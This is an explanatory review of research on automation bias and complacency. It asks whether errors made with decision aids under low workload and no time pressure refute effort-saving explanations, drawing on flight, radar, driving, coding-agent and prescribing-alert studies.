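# Automation bias when workload is low and time is plentiful: does it refute effort-saving explanations?

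## What is automation bias, and how is saving effort supposed to explain it?

A decision aid flags problems or recommends an answer while a person makes the decision. Examples include cockpit alerts and AI assistants that suggest diagnoses to doctors. Most aids are right most of the time, and people often do better with them than without. Automation bias is the tendency to use an aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself, which leads to errors when the aid is wrong. Researchers documented it among pilots in the 1990s and have since found it in radiology, pathology and electronic prescribing.

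The usual explanation for automation bias is that relying on the aid saves mental effort. This is easier to believe of a pilot watching several instruments than of a rested person with one task and no deadline, yet both make some of the same errors. Whether the rested person's errors refute the explanation depends on exactly what it claims and on which kind of pressure is absent.

An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it. A writer types "form" for "from", the spell-checker doesn't underline it, and the writer misses the mistake. A commission error is following an aid's wrong advice even though contrary information was available. A driver follows the satnav past a "road closed" sign. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell and colleagues, 2017) found both errors among people using prescribing software, who overlooked mistakes that triggered no alert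 and acted on alerts that were clinically wrong.

Following bad advice from an automated system counts as automation bias only if other available information contradicts the advice. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) gives the example of a pilot who follows a bad navigation instruction. The pilot shows automation bias if the flight instruments contradict the instruction, but not if nothing does.

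Checking, which papers often call verification, means comparing the aid's output with independent information before accepting it. Rereading the letter and looking up at the road sign are both checks. A check can take anything from a glance to an hour of reasoning. Verification complexity is the amount of information and reasoning needed to tell whether the aid is right.

Complacency is monitoring an automated system less often than is warranted, so that its failures go unnoticed. It describes how people watch a system over time, whereas an omission error is a single missed event, so someone can be complacent for months before a failure reveals it. Researchers disagree about how separate complacency and automation bias are. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) proposed one model for both, and *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*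 (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, uses the terms interchangeably. Keeping them separate is safer here, because experiments on watching a system and experiments on accepting its advice may give different results.

Some definitions of automation bias already include a cause. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) quotes a 1996 description by Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who coined the term, of automated cues being used as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a rule of thumb that spares a person the full analysis, so this wording makes the effort explanation almost true by definition. Jovchevski and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that errors caused by an unreasonable workload fall outside the concept, which would mean that extreme overload cannot cause automation bias. Neither stipulation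 helps answer an empirical question, so it is better to define the bias by what people do with the aid's output and leave the cause open.

### The flight-simulation experiment

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published one of the clearest early demonstrations of automation bias in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes the study in detail. Eighty undergraduates worked one at a time at a simplified flight simulator, for eight trials of a little over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, which took more of their attention than any other task. At the same time, they had to press one button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map and another whenever any of four gauges entered its red zone. They had ten seconds to respond to a gauge before it returned to normal.

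Half of the students had an aid, a panel that announced events and recommended responses. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive for another six, so Skitka rates it 94% reliable on each count. The experimenters told these students that the aid could err but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The students could therefore settle any doubt by looking at another part of the same screen.

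Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it failed to announce. Students without an aid missed an average of 0.18 of the same six. Any button press counted as noticing an event, even a wrong one, so the missed events are those to which students did not react at all.

When the aid gave a wrong directive, students followed it 3.92 times out of six. Only one student resisted all six, and 23% followed every one. This figure has no comparison group, because students without an aid had no directives to follow. As percentages, the aided students missed 41% of the unannounced events, against 3% without the aid, and obeyed 65% of the wrong directives. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported the same percentages from the published paper. (In one passage of the NASA report Skitka credits the aided students with 65% accuracy on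 the unannounced events. The means imply 59%; the 65% looks like the commission figure in the wrong place.)

The aid was still worth having. On the 88 events that it handled correctly, aided students gave 83.03 right responses and unaided students 71.85. Over all 100 events the aided group scored 88.67, which Skitka remarks is almost equal to the aid's overall reliability of 88%. The match is a coincidence, because the students relied heavily on the aid but did not always follow it. They responded wrongly to about five of the events that it announced correctly, and made up for those errors by catching some of its failures.

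The experiment establishes that the errors are real and that having an aid produces the omissions. But three tasks ran at once and the gauge events expired after ten seconds, so it doesn't show what people do when they can take their time. Its results fit an explanation based on overload as well as any other.

It also contains a result that is awkward for the view that aids save effort. The two groups rated the session as equally difficult and reported trying equally hard. Aided students also didn't track the moving target any better, as they might have if the aid had freed some attention for it. But the questionnaire was a crude measure of effort. In its effort items, students reported whether they had tried to improve their tracking, or to respond faster, on every trial. Those answers reflect motivation more than mental effort, and no item covered how much work the gauges took.

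*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) reports a similar result for 17 military aviators, who handled several simulated flight tasks with automation available for each. The more time they left the automation on, the better they performed, but they did not report a lower workload. A sample this small is only weak evidence that the automation gave no relief. Still, the workload ratings in both studies did not confirm that using automation saved effort, so this remains an inference from behaviour.

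### The effort explanation

Mosier and Skitka's explanation draws on the "cognitive miser", a phrase from social psychology for people's tendency to put as little thought into a decision as they can. In the simulator, a student without an aid has to look at each gauge, judge whether it has entered the red zone and choose the button. With an aid, the student can read the conclusion in a message. Checking the gauge as well would repeat that work and almost never change the decision. According to this explanation, the student therefore looks less often or stops looking, which leads to mistakes only on the rare occasions when the aid is wrong.

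Omission errors follow from the same habit. If the aid announces almost every event, the student starts to treat the absence of a message as a sign that nothing needs doing, and waits for announcements instead of searching for events. Skitka and her colleagues wrote that "most people will take the road of least cognitive effort", a line quoted in Aviation Today.

This kind of reliance varies in degree. In the extreme case, as Dzindolet and colleagues describe it, a person adopts the aid's answer at once. In milder cases, the person still works on the problem but gives the aid's answer too much weight. Their example is a 1994 study by Layton, Smith and McCoy, in which many pilots who received a poor flight plan from an aid explored fewer alternatives than pilots who received none. This is better evidence for the effort explanation than a count of errors, because it shows that the pilots searched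 less. But it is not conclusive, since a pilot who thought the plan was good enough would also have stopped looking, without any wish to save effort.

The same argument now appears in writing about language models. According to *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, when a recommendation is fluent and coherent, clinicians put less effort into their own interpretation and are more likely to accept the recommendation uncritically.

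Mosier and Skitka listed two possible causes besides effort. People may trust the aid as an authority that knows better than they do. They may also feel less responsible for a job they share with a machine and slacken, as members of a group often do. The flight-simulation data give both explanations some support. Students who felt the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of .44) and more commission errors (.66). Students who believed it made them more accurate also made more of both (.44 and .59). They answered these questions after the session, so their answers may partly describe what they had just done rather than what caused it.

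The three causes overlap. Someone who monitors less closely because the machine seems to have the job covered is also putting in less effort. The shared-responsibility and cognitive-miser explanations differ on why the person makes less effort, and counting errors cannot reveal the reason.

### Three versions of the explanation

The claim that people rely on aids to save effort can mean several things, and writers on the subject often switch between them. This report uses the labels "overload", "miser" and "cost-benefit" only to distinguish these versions. They are not established names for rival schools, and one author may hold more than one version.

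On the overload version, people lean on the aid because other demands use up their attention, and they would check its output if they could. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* gives a typical statement of this view, that human attention is finite and overreliance gets worse with multiple tasks, complexity or fatigue. Parasuraman and Manzey likewise concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. The aviators whom Ranes and colleagues studied partly fit this explanation, since they accepted the automation's prompts more often when they reported a higher workload. But accepting a prompt is not in itself an error, and many of those prompts will have been right.

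In the flight-simulation experiment, Skitka found that students who followed more of the wrong directives tended to rate the task as less difficult. This is slight evidence against overload as the cause of their errors, since overloaded students would probably have rated the task as more difficult. But following the directives may have led to the lower ratings, because doing what the panel recommends is easier than checking it.

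According to the miser version, people avoid thinking by default, so they take a mental shortcut whenever one is offered, even when they aren't busy. A student with nothing to do except watch four gauges would still come to wait for the aid's announcements. Romeo and Conti treat the miser and overload versions as explaining different parts of the bias. They attribute some of it to limits of attention and working memory, and some to a general tendency to minimise effort.

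In the cost-benefit version, people are less lazy and more calculating, though the calculation need not be conscious. They check only when the expected gain exceeds the cost of checking. In an informal account of this kind by Dzindolet and colleagues, the importance of the outcome grows with the rewards for success and the penalties for failure. The costs of doing the work oneself grow with the number of other tasks, fatigue, boredom and "cognitive overhead", the trouble of switching between automated and manual work. When importance outweighs these costs, people put in the effort and rely on the aid less. Otherwise, they let the aid decide.

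Dzindolet and colleagues apply this idea to combat, where a mistake can kill. They suggest that over-reliance might not occur there at all, and mention Gulf War soldiers who reported switching their automated systems off. A few interviews are weak evidence for such a strong claim, but the example shows how the cost-benefit and miser versions differ. If people weigh the benefits of checking against the effort, they should check more when the stakes are higher or checking is easier. If they take shortcuts out of habit, higher stakes should make little difference.

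The three versions also disagree about what happens when the pressure comes off:

| Version | Prediction when workload and time pressure are removed | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Overload | People check, and errors fall to roughly the level of people without an aid | Errors stay common although people have attention and time to spare |
| Miser | Errors stay about as common, because the shortcut is still on offer | People check thoroughly once they have the time, or check more when the stakes rise |
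| Cost-benefit | Errors fall where a check is easy or a mistake is expensive, and persist where checking is laborious or seems unlikely to pay | Errors stay common where a check costs almost nothing and a mistake costs a great deal |

Only the overload version depends entirely on pressure. If errors persist without pressure, that counts against the overload version, at least as a complete explanation, but not against the other two. The miser version predicts that errors will persist. The cost-benefit version allows for it, which makes the version hard to refute but also weakens it, because a defender can explain almost any unchecked error by supposing that checking felt like too much effort. The version makes a testable claim only where researchers measure or vary the effort of checking separately from the errors they want to explain.

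All three versions assume that people save effort by not looking for contrary information or not thinking it through. That assumption makes it much harder to explain why someone would look at the contrary information, understand it and follow the aid anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues call this "strong" automation bias and attribute it to excessive trust.

### Four ways of being under no pressure

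"Low workload", "no time pressure", "single task" and "rested" are different conditions, though they can all sound like descriptions of the same relaxed situation. An experiment can meet one of them and none of the others.

Workload is the sum of the demands that all current tasks place on a person. Cognitive load is the mental demand that the person experiences, which researchers usually measure with rating scales. A single task can still be demanding. A radiologist with one difficult scan and an empty afternoon may be at the limit of what she can hold in mind. Doing two trivial tasks at once, such as sorting post while waiting for a kettle to boil, may take very little mental effort. Romeo and Conti, drawing on a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, report that automation bias is more closely associated with cognitive load than with multitasking itself, and that people are more likely to trust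 an aid too much when it is harder to check. If so, people given only one task may still face the cognitive load that matters more for automation bias.

In a self-paced task, people decide how long to spend, but the lack of time pressure does not make the reasoning any easier. It also matters which part of the task is self-paced. In one experiment that Dzindolet and colleagues describe, students looked at about 200 photographs of terrain and judged whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated detector gave its verdict before they answered, and they could then take as long as they liked. They erred 27% of the time when the detector was wrong and 13% of the time when it was right. But each photograph had appeared for only about three quarters of a second and could not be viewed again, so students had almost no time to check the detector's verdict, however long they spent thinking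 about it.

Being rested is a state of the person, not a feature of the task. A night guard watching a quiet monitor at five in the morning can be exhausted despite having one task, little to do and no deadline. Checking may take more effort for that guard than for a rested colleague on a busy day shift. Boredom is different from tiredness, since a well-slept person can still find a dull check hard to face, and Dzindolet and colleagues list the two as separate burdens.

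By these measures the flight-simulation experiment was neither single-task nor self-paced. Its students may well have been rested, since the trials lasted little more than an hour in total, with a break in the middle, but nobody measured fatigue. The differences matter most for the overload version, which attributes errors to whatever uses up attention. A second task, a short deadline, a difficult problem or a bad night's sleep can each do that, so an experiment that removes one of them and still finds errors has ruled out only that source of overload. For the cost-benefit version, removing any one of them reduces the effort of checking but doesn't eliminate it, because somebody still has to find the independent information and compare it with the aid's answer.

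## Do people miss an automated system's failures when watching it is their only task?

Giving people an automated system to watch and nothing else to do removes the most obvious source of overload. If the overload version is right, they should then catch the system's failures about as well as people who work without automation. Several experiments have tested this with simulated radar screens and cockpit gauges, and they supply the best evidence that the overload version has. Most of the people in them did catch the failures. The exceptions came mainly late in a session, and more recent work suggests that people also miss failures that are hard to see. (These experiments test complacency, not whether people follow wrong advice.)

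### Two hours at a radar screen

In the late 1980s the US Federal Aviation Administration planned to automate much of air traffic control, which would leave controllers watching for the computers' mistakes. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, tested how well people would do this. Forty students each spent two hours at a simulated radar screen on which sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths. The hard part was noticing when two aircraft on the same path had the same altitude, because the students had to keep comparing numbers. Half of the students had an aid that announced these pairs. The researchers warned these students that the aid would miss a few pairs, and that catching those was an important part of their task.

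The aid missed two pairs per student, one about fifteen minutes into the session and one near the end. Each stayed on the screen for 90 seconds. The researchers compared the aided students with unaided students who faced the same pairs:

| | Pair about 15 minutes in | Pair near the end |
|---|---|---|
| Students with the aid | 20 of 20 noticed it, after 28.2 seconds on average | 15 of 20 noticed it, after 26.0 seconds |
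| Students without the aid | 20 of 20 noticed it, after 14.1 seconds on average | 16 of 20 noticed it, after 23.9 seconds |

The aided students took twice as long as the unaided students over the first pair, but the difference at the end of the session was small and could easily be chance. Thackray and Touchstone had expected the gap to grow, because they thought the aided students would search less and less. The aided students also didn't report making less effort, which matches the ratings in Skitka's flight simulation.

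This is good evidence against severe complacency, but it can't rule out a milder kind. With 20 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a true difference of 20 percentage points at the end of the session. The first failure may also have taught the aided students to watch more closely, and the researchers suspected that the warning had kept these students motivated. The 90-second limit was also generous. In the flight simulation, a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, so a response that counted as a detection at the radar screen could have come too late there.

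### The same gauges with and without other work

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, thought the radar task had given complacency too little chance to develop. *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) reports that they blamed the short session and the single task, because pilots' incident reports linked complacency to having many jobs at once. Session length turned out to be a poor explanation, since their own participants became complacent after about 20 minutes.

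Forty people took part in two experiments using a flight simulation. In the multitask version, participants tracked a target by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored a set of gauges and corrected malfunctions. Participants had to step in when the routine missed one. For some, the routine corrected a constant share of malfunctions, either 87.5% or 56.25%. For the others, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. Participants whose routine had constant reliability detected 33% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 82% for those whose routine varied. When monitoring the gauges was their only task, people detected nearly every failure, however reliable the automation was.

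Researchers usually infer that complacency consists of moving attention to competing tasks. A target drifts away as soon as the pilot neglects it, but a gauge under automatic control can usually go unwatched without harm. A pilot with both tasks will therefore favour the target, while one with only the gauges has no reason to look elsewhere. Parasuraman and Manzey later based their conclusion about complacency largely on this inference.

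However, overload alone doesn't explain the multitask results. People with variable automation had the same three tasks as everyone else and still caught 82% of the failures, so good monitoring was possible under that workload. The workload gave people a reason to look away, and consistent automation seems to have led them to think they could do so safely.

Prinzel reports that people monitored constant automation equally poorly whether it handled 87.5% of malfunctions or only 56.25%. The cost-benefit version has trouble explaining this, because a check is useful far more often when the automation misses nearly half of all malfunctions than when it misses one in eight. A defender could reply that people who rarely look at the gauges don't find out how often the automation fails. Prinzel also describes a 1997 follow-up in which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the gauges from the edge of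 the screen to the centre. People with constant automation still missed failures, so the gauges' original position doesn't explain the misses.

The single-task result counts against the strict form of the miser version, because participants could have left the gauges to the automation but checked them anyway. However, the result doesn't distinguish the overload version from the cost-benefit version. Participants could read the gauges at a glance and had no target to track at the same time, so they gave up almost nothing by checking. Both versions predict that people will check in those conditions. To tell them apart, researchers would need to give people a single task in which checking is laborious.

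Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, ran half of that test. Their participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays, some more mentally demanding to monitor than others. They monitored the demanding displays less well, and they also did worse as the automation became more reliable and as they gained experience with it. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, a dissertation on the same two studies, ranks the complexity of monitoring among the most important influences. Because every participant also had to fly the aircraft, the studies don't show whether people with nothing else to do would have monitored the demanding displays less well.

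### A single failure

Even the more reliable automation in the 1993 experiments missed one malfunction in eight, so participants had regular reminders that it could fail. Real automation may run for months without a fault. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, made the task more realistic by having the automation fail only once, either early or late in the session. They compared three conditions:

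- People who monitored the gauges while also doing the tracking and fuel tasks were the most likely to miss the failure, and missed it more often when it came late.
- People who monitored the same gauges with no other task did better, with no clear decline between early and late failures.
- People with the simplest task, a basic visual discrimination with nothing else to do, detected the failure less often when it came late.

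The difference between the first two groups again supports the overload version, this time with a failure rare enough to resemble real life. The result for the simplest task is harder to explain by overload. People doing that task had the least to do, yet their detection declined, while detection held up among people with the more complex gauges. One possible reason is that too little stimulation also harms attention, a theory that rivals overload. Another is that a simple task can still be tiring to keep up.

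### Why uneventful watching may be hard work

People get worse at detecting rare events the longer they watch for them, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Norman Mackworth began studying it in 1943, when the British air force wanted to know why its radar operators were missing German submarines. He had people watch a pointer that moved in regular steps, like a clock hand, and report when it occasionally jumped a double step. Detection fell steeply in the first half hour of a two-hour watch and more gradually after that (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*).

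Mackworth's observers showed a vigilance decrement without an automated aid, so the decrement alone is not a sign of complacency. To attribute it to automation, researchers have to show that people who watch an automated system decline more than people who do the same job without one. In Thackray and Touchstone's radar study, every miss came in the last half hour, but students with and without the aid missed almost the same number, so the aid doesn't seem to be why their attention faded.

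Researchers long thought vigilance tasks were undemanding and blamed under-stimulation for the decline in performance over time. In 2008, Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argued in *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* that these tasks are demanding. They pointed out that people who do them rate their mental workload as high and report more distress and less engagement afterwards, especially when the task is difficult. They also cited measurements of blood flow in the brain as a sign of how much work the task requires. On this view, a watcher has to keep making the same judgement with no chance to recover, and gradually runs short of the mental resources needed to make it well.

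If Warm and colleagues are right, a person whose only task is monitoring could still be overloaded when they miss a failure late in the session. The overload version would then be consistent with the decline in Molloy and Parasuraman's simplest task. But it would also be as hard to refute as the cost-benefit version, unless researchers measure load separately from misses.

The radar experiment has some evidence for each side. Students without the aid took an average of 19.8 seconds to spot aircraft at the same altitude in the first hour, and 30.4 seconds in the second. But they noticed just as quickly in both hours when three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude, and nobody missed one of those events, so they were evidently still scanning the screen. They had become slower at comparing the numbers, which takes more thought, and this fits the idea that watching wears people out. On the other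 hand, students in both groups recalled needing only an average amount of effort, and no more at the end than at the beginning. Their boredom roughly doubled, from 3.1 to 6.1 on a nine-point scale, and they felt more tired.

The effect of incentives is another reason to doubt that people simply run out of mental resources. In *Designing for human attention*, Sharpe and Tyndall describe a 2015 experiment by Hopstaken and colleagues, who told tired participants that the time remaining depended on how well they did. Their accuracy then returned to its initial level. If they had exhausted their ability to concentrate, the promise of finishing early shouldn't have restored it. But the effect may not last. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study in which rewards improved performance only briefly, and also discuss whether the brain keeps an energy reserve for short bursts of effort.

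The results on incentives fit the opportunity-cost model, in which people continually weigh the benefit of staying on a task against the other things they could do, often without being aware of it. This model is close to the cost-benefit version, except that even someone with a single task always has an alternative, because they can daydream. As the session goes on without a failure, paying attention seems less worthwhile and daydreaming more attractive. Higher stakes should then reduce the decline, and Hemmerich and colleagues mention a mammography study that found no loss of sensitivity over time. That one study cannot establish that the stakes were the reason, since reading mammograms differs from watching a pointer in many other ways.

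Researchers have not settled which explanation is right. Rann and Almor (2025), in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, had 123 people detect targets while following a moving object in a driving simulator for about twelve minutes. Some measures worsened over time in ways that fit overload, and others in ways that fit under-stimulation or opportunity cost. Rann and Almor concluded that a combination of the three explained the results best.

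### Watching cars and coding agents

Partly automated cars have made monitoring an everyday task. The car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches for hazards it may not handle. *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018) reports a simulator experiment in which drivers detected fewer hazards and reacted to them more slowly as the drive went on. They also rated the monitoring as demanding and stressful, as Warm and colleagues would predict.

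That result alone doesn't show that automation made the drivers worse, because people who steer for themselves also become less attentive. *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* (Greenlee, Delucia and Newton, 2024) later compared the two groups and found a steeper decline among drivers of automated cars. If competing tasks were the main problem, manual drivers should have declined more, since they have to steer as well as look for hazards. But steering also keeps a driver's eyes on the road, so manual drivers check for many hazards as they steer, while drivers of automated cars have to make themselves look.

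AI agents that carry out whole tasks give their users a similar role, though the failures can be much harder to see than a gauge reading in its red zone. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied 36 people who supervised a coding agent. Each participant had six short programming tasks, one at a time, and moved on when the code had passed automatic tests and they were satisfied with it. They knew that the tests covered only basic functions. In two tasks, the agent wrote code that passed the tests but contained a defect, which participants could find only by reading the code closely, reasoning about the requirements or running their own tests.

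Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. They had no second task and decided for themselves when to stop, so competing work cannot explain the misses. In 79% of the tasks where they left the defect in place, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at four or five out of five. By contrast, they readily recognised that something was wrong when the tests failed visibly.

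Some participants may have been unable to find the defects. Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%. No group wrote the code without an agent, so it isn't clear how many of the errors people would have made on their own. But participants also spent much less time on the tasks where they missed the defect, an average of 5.8 minutes compared with 10.8 on the others. Part of that difference is the time it takes to repair a defect after finding it. The rest suggests that many stopped checking early, as the cost-benefit version predicts when a check is laborious and the code already looks finished. Either way, the near-perfect detection in the 1993 single-task experiment does not extend to failures that take several minutes of reasoning to find.

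Discovering one failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. When a silent defect came immediately after a task with a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from just six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Participants fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second half, after seeing how their earlier solutions had really performed.

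*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the user catches them. People's success with variable automation in 1993 gives some reason to think that regular failures would keep users alert. But if one correct result is enough to relax them again, the planted errors would have to be frequent, and each would add to the work of checking.

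## Do people still follow wrong advice when they have one task and set their own pace?

People whose only task is to watch a few gauges catch almost every failure of the automation that controls the gauges. A doctor whose software warns that a drug is unsafe for a patient has only one decision to make, perhaps with no deadline, but can't read the answer off a gauge. In tasks like this, people often follow wrong advice from a decision aid and miss problems that it doesn't flag. The clearest evidence comes from medical students who prescribed drugs on a simulated system. Studies of radiologists mostly agree with it but are harder to interpret, and a recent trial with a language model had no unaided comparison group.

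### The review that challenged the multitasking view

The prevailing view in human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, was that automation bias occurs only when people have several tasks at once. This view drew on experiments like the 1993 gauge study. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, compared this literature with research from health care. Of the 890 papers they found from 1983 to 2015, 40 met their criteria. They included a study only if people made errors while using automation, could have checked whether it was right, and could have done the task by hand. The last two conditions exclude people who had no choice but to trust the machine.

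Lyell and Coiera then grouped the tasks, noted whether people had other work at the same time, and rated each task for verification complexity. A person can check a gauge by reading it once and comparing the reading with a marked zone, but checking a drug warning requires knowing the patient's conditions, allergies, test results and other medicines, as well as which combinations are dangerous.

In a later experiment, Lyell and his colleagues measured this by counting "information elements". Each condition, symptom, test result, allergy or requested medicine is one element, and any two might interact. Six elements can form 15 pairs, while seventeen can form 136. Most of those pairs are harmless and a trained person will skip them, but the amount of checking can still grow quickly as elements are added.

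The review found automation bias in single tasks, typically diagnostic tasks with high verification complexity rather than monitoring tasks. The older view was therefore roughly right about monitoring but wrong as a general rule. It probably lasted because most of the research came from aviation and process control, where people mainly monitor. Only six of the 40 studies came from health care.

Verification complexity could also reconcile the two sets of results. According to *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, which draws on the review, complexity seems to add up across tasks that people do at the same time. A gauge that is easy to check alone would then be part of a harder job when the pilot also has to track a target and manage fuel.

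A few sound studies are enough for the review to show that automation bias can occur in single tasks. Showing that verification complexity causes it is harder, because diagnosis differs from monitoring in other ways too. For example, people who diagnose often can't be sure of the answer even after checking, so they have more reason to defer to an aid. Few of the 40 studies reported a statistical comparison with people working without automation. Testing the causal claim would require an experiment that keeps the task the same and varies how much there is to check.

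### Prescribing with faulty alerts

The prescribing experiment did that with 120 students in the last two years of a medical degree, who would soon be prescribing as junior doctors. Each student worked through nine fictional cases on a simulated prescribing system. Each case gave a short patient history and a list of medicines to prescribe, including one that was dangerous for that patient and that the student was supposed to leave out. A clinical pharmacist judged one of the nine possible errors potentially lethal, five serious and three significant.

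Each student had three cases without any alerts, three in which the system correctly warned about the dangerous medicine, and three in which it gave no alert about the dangerous medicine and warned about a safe one instead. In those last three cases, a student could make an omission error, by prescribing the dangerous medicine, and a commission error, by leaving out the safe one. The researchers randomised which cases came with which alerts, so differences between the conditions don't come from some cases being harder.

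The system included a standard Australian drug reference, which students could open from the patient's chart, the order screen or the alert. The researchers told students that the alerts were highly accurate but had occasionally been wrong, and that they "should always double check" with the reference. If the two disagreed, students were to believe the reference. In the cases without alerts, students knew that nothing was checking their work.

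The researchers also varied how much information each case contained. Low-complexity cases had six information elements, including three medicines to prescribe, while high-complexity cases had seventeen, including eight medicines. A third set consisted of low-complexity cases in which the system interrupted students while they were looking at drug information with a dose calculation that required holding three facts in memory.

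| Type of case | Missed the dangerous medicine: no alerts | Missed it: correct alerts | Missed it: wrong alerts | Left out the safe medicine: no alerts | Left it out: wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low complexity | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% | 3.3% | 69.2% |
| Low complexity, interrupted | 54.8% | 8.2% | 79.3% | 6.0% | 59.5% |
| High complexity | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% | 12.5% | 64.2% |

Even in the simplest cases, with three medicines and no interruption, the share of students who missed the dangerous medicine rose by 33 percentage points when the system gave no alert. A false alert raised the share who left out a safe medicine by 66 points. The comparison used the same students, so differences in ability between groups can't explain these large effects.

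Without alerts, 45.8% of the students missed the dangerous medicine. Only the increase to 79.2% with incorrect alerts counts as automation bias, and the other misses reflect how hard the students found the task. Correct alerts cut the misses to 7.5%, so a student who had learned to rely on the alerts was relying on an aid that, when it worked, was much better than their own judgement.

However, the alerts were much less reliable than the students had reason to expect. In half of the cases with alerts, the system was wrong about two medicines. A student who opened the reference regularly could have noticed this within a few cases. The large number of remaining errors suggests that many students either didn't look or didn't act on what they saw.

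The commission figure probably overstates how much students believed the alerts. Students made this error by not prescribing a medicine, which may have seemed safer to those who couldn't decide whether an alert was right. Leaving out a medicine that a patient needs is also harmful, which is why the researchers counted it as an error. However, the instructions gave students a way to settle the doubt, and some used it. Students who overrode false alerts often explained that the reference listed no such problem.

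#### Why more complexity made no difference

When alerts were wrong, students' omission error rate was 4.2 percentage points lower in the high-complexity cases, which had seventeen elements, than in the low-complexity cases, and their commission error rate was 5.0 points lower. Chance could easily account for both differences, but if verification complexity drives automation bias, both rates should have been higher in the high-complexity cases. Interruptions made no significant difference either. The researchers suggest that half-finished orders on the screen helped students pick up where they had stopped.

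The researchers suggest this may be because the cases did not differ enough in difficulty. Without alerts, students missed the dangerous medicine about as often with eight medicines on the list as with three. If the longer cases were no harder to do alone, comparing them with the shorter ones was a weak test of the effect of difficulty. But students rated the longer cases as more demanding, so the manipulation had some effect.

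Another explanation is that a false alert takes about as long to check in either type of case. The student only has to look up the medicine it names, and the alert both described the supposed problem and gave access to the right entry in the reference. To catch a dangerous medicine that triggered no alert, a student may have to look up everything on the list, which takes longer with eight medicines. The effort of catching a false alert therefore varied much less than the number of elements did, so it isn't surprising that commission errors didn't rise, though their 69% rate in the easiest cases is more surprising.

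A 2014 study by Goddard and colleagues also found that difficulty had no effect on commission errors. It asked general practitioners which drugs they would prescribe for written cases, and harder cases lowered their accuracy when they had no aid. Complexity did have an effect in Bailey and Scerbo's simulator, where people were also flying by hand. It may have a greater effect when other work already takes up some of a person's attention, or it may have an effect only up to a level that all of the prescribing cases exceeded. No experiment has yet distinguished between these possibilities.

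### How much the students checked

Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, analysed the computer logs from the same experiment. They excluded the interrupted cases, leaving six per student. They report that the experiment imposed no time limit and no competing demands. The median student took 2 minutes 45 seconds over a low-complexity case and 5 minutes 25 seconds over a high-complexity one.

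Students opened the drug reference at least once in 64.7% of cases. Thirty-four of the 120 students used it in all six cases, and eleven never opened it, despite the instruction to double-check. The other 75 checked only some cases.

The alerts changed both how long students checked and where they looked. In cases where students opened the reference, they spent an average of 34% of their time in it with no alerts, 26.6% with wrong alerts and 18.2% with correct ones. They looked up the dangerous medicine about as often with a correct alert as with no alerts, but less often when the system failed to flag it. Students still looked things up when they had the aid, but they neglected the medicine it failed to flag, as the usual account of omission errors predicts.

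Students who made errors spent less of their time checking the reference. Those who made omission errors spent 24.7% of their time in it, compared with 28.4% for those who didn't. In the wrong-alert cases, students who made commission errors spent 23.6% of their time there, compared with 29.7% for those who didn't. When alerts were wrong, students who didn't open the relevant entry also made more errors of both kinds, in both short and long cases.

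The evidence that alerts reduced checking is stronger than the evidence that reduced checking caused errors. The researchers controlled whether students had alerts, so the alerts did cause the drop in checking. But the students decided how much to check, and those who checked more may also have been more knowledgeable or more careful. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera think it very likely that reduced checking caused errors. That is plausible, since a student who doesn't know about an interaction can hardly discover it without looking it up, but the differences of four to six percentage points in viewing time are small compared with the size of the bias.

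Many students also made errors after opening the relevant entry. Of those who opened the entry for the dangerous medicine, 35% missed the problem when they had no alerts and 46% missed it when the alerts were wrong. Of those who opened the entry that contradicted a false alert, 45.9% followed the alert anyway. Failure to look therefore leaves a large share of the errors unexplained if it is the only explanation.

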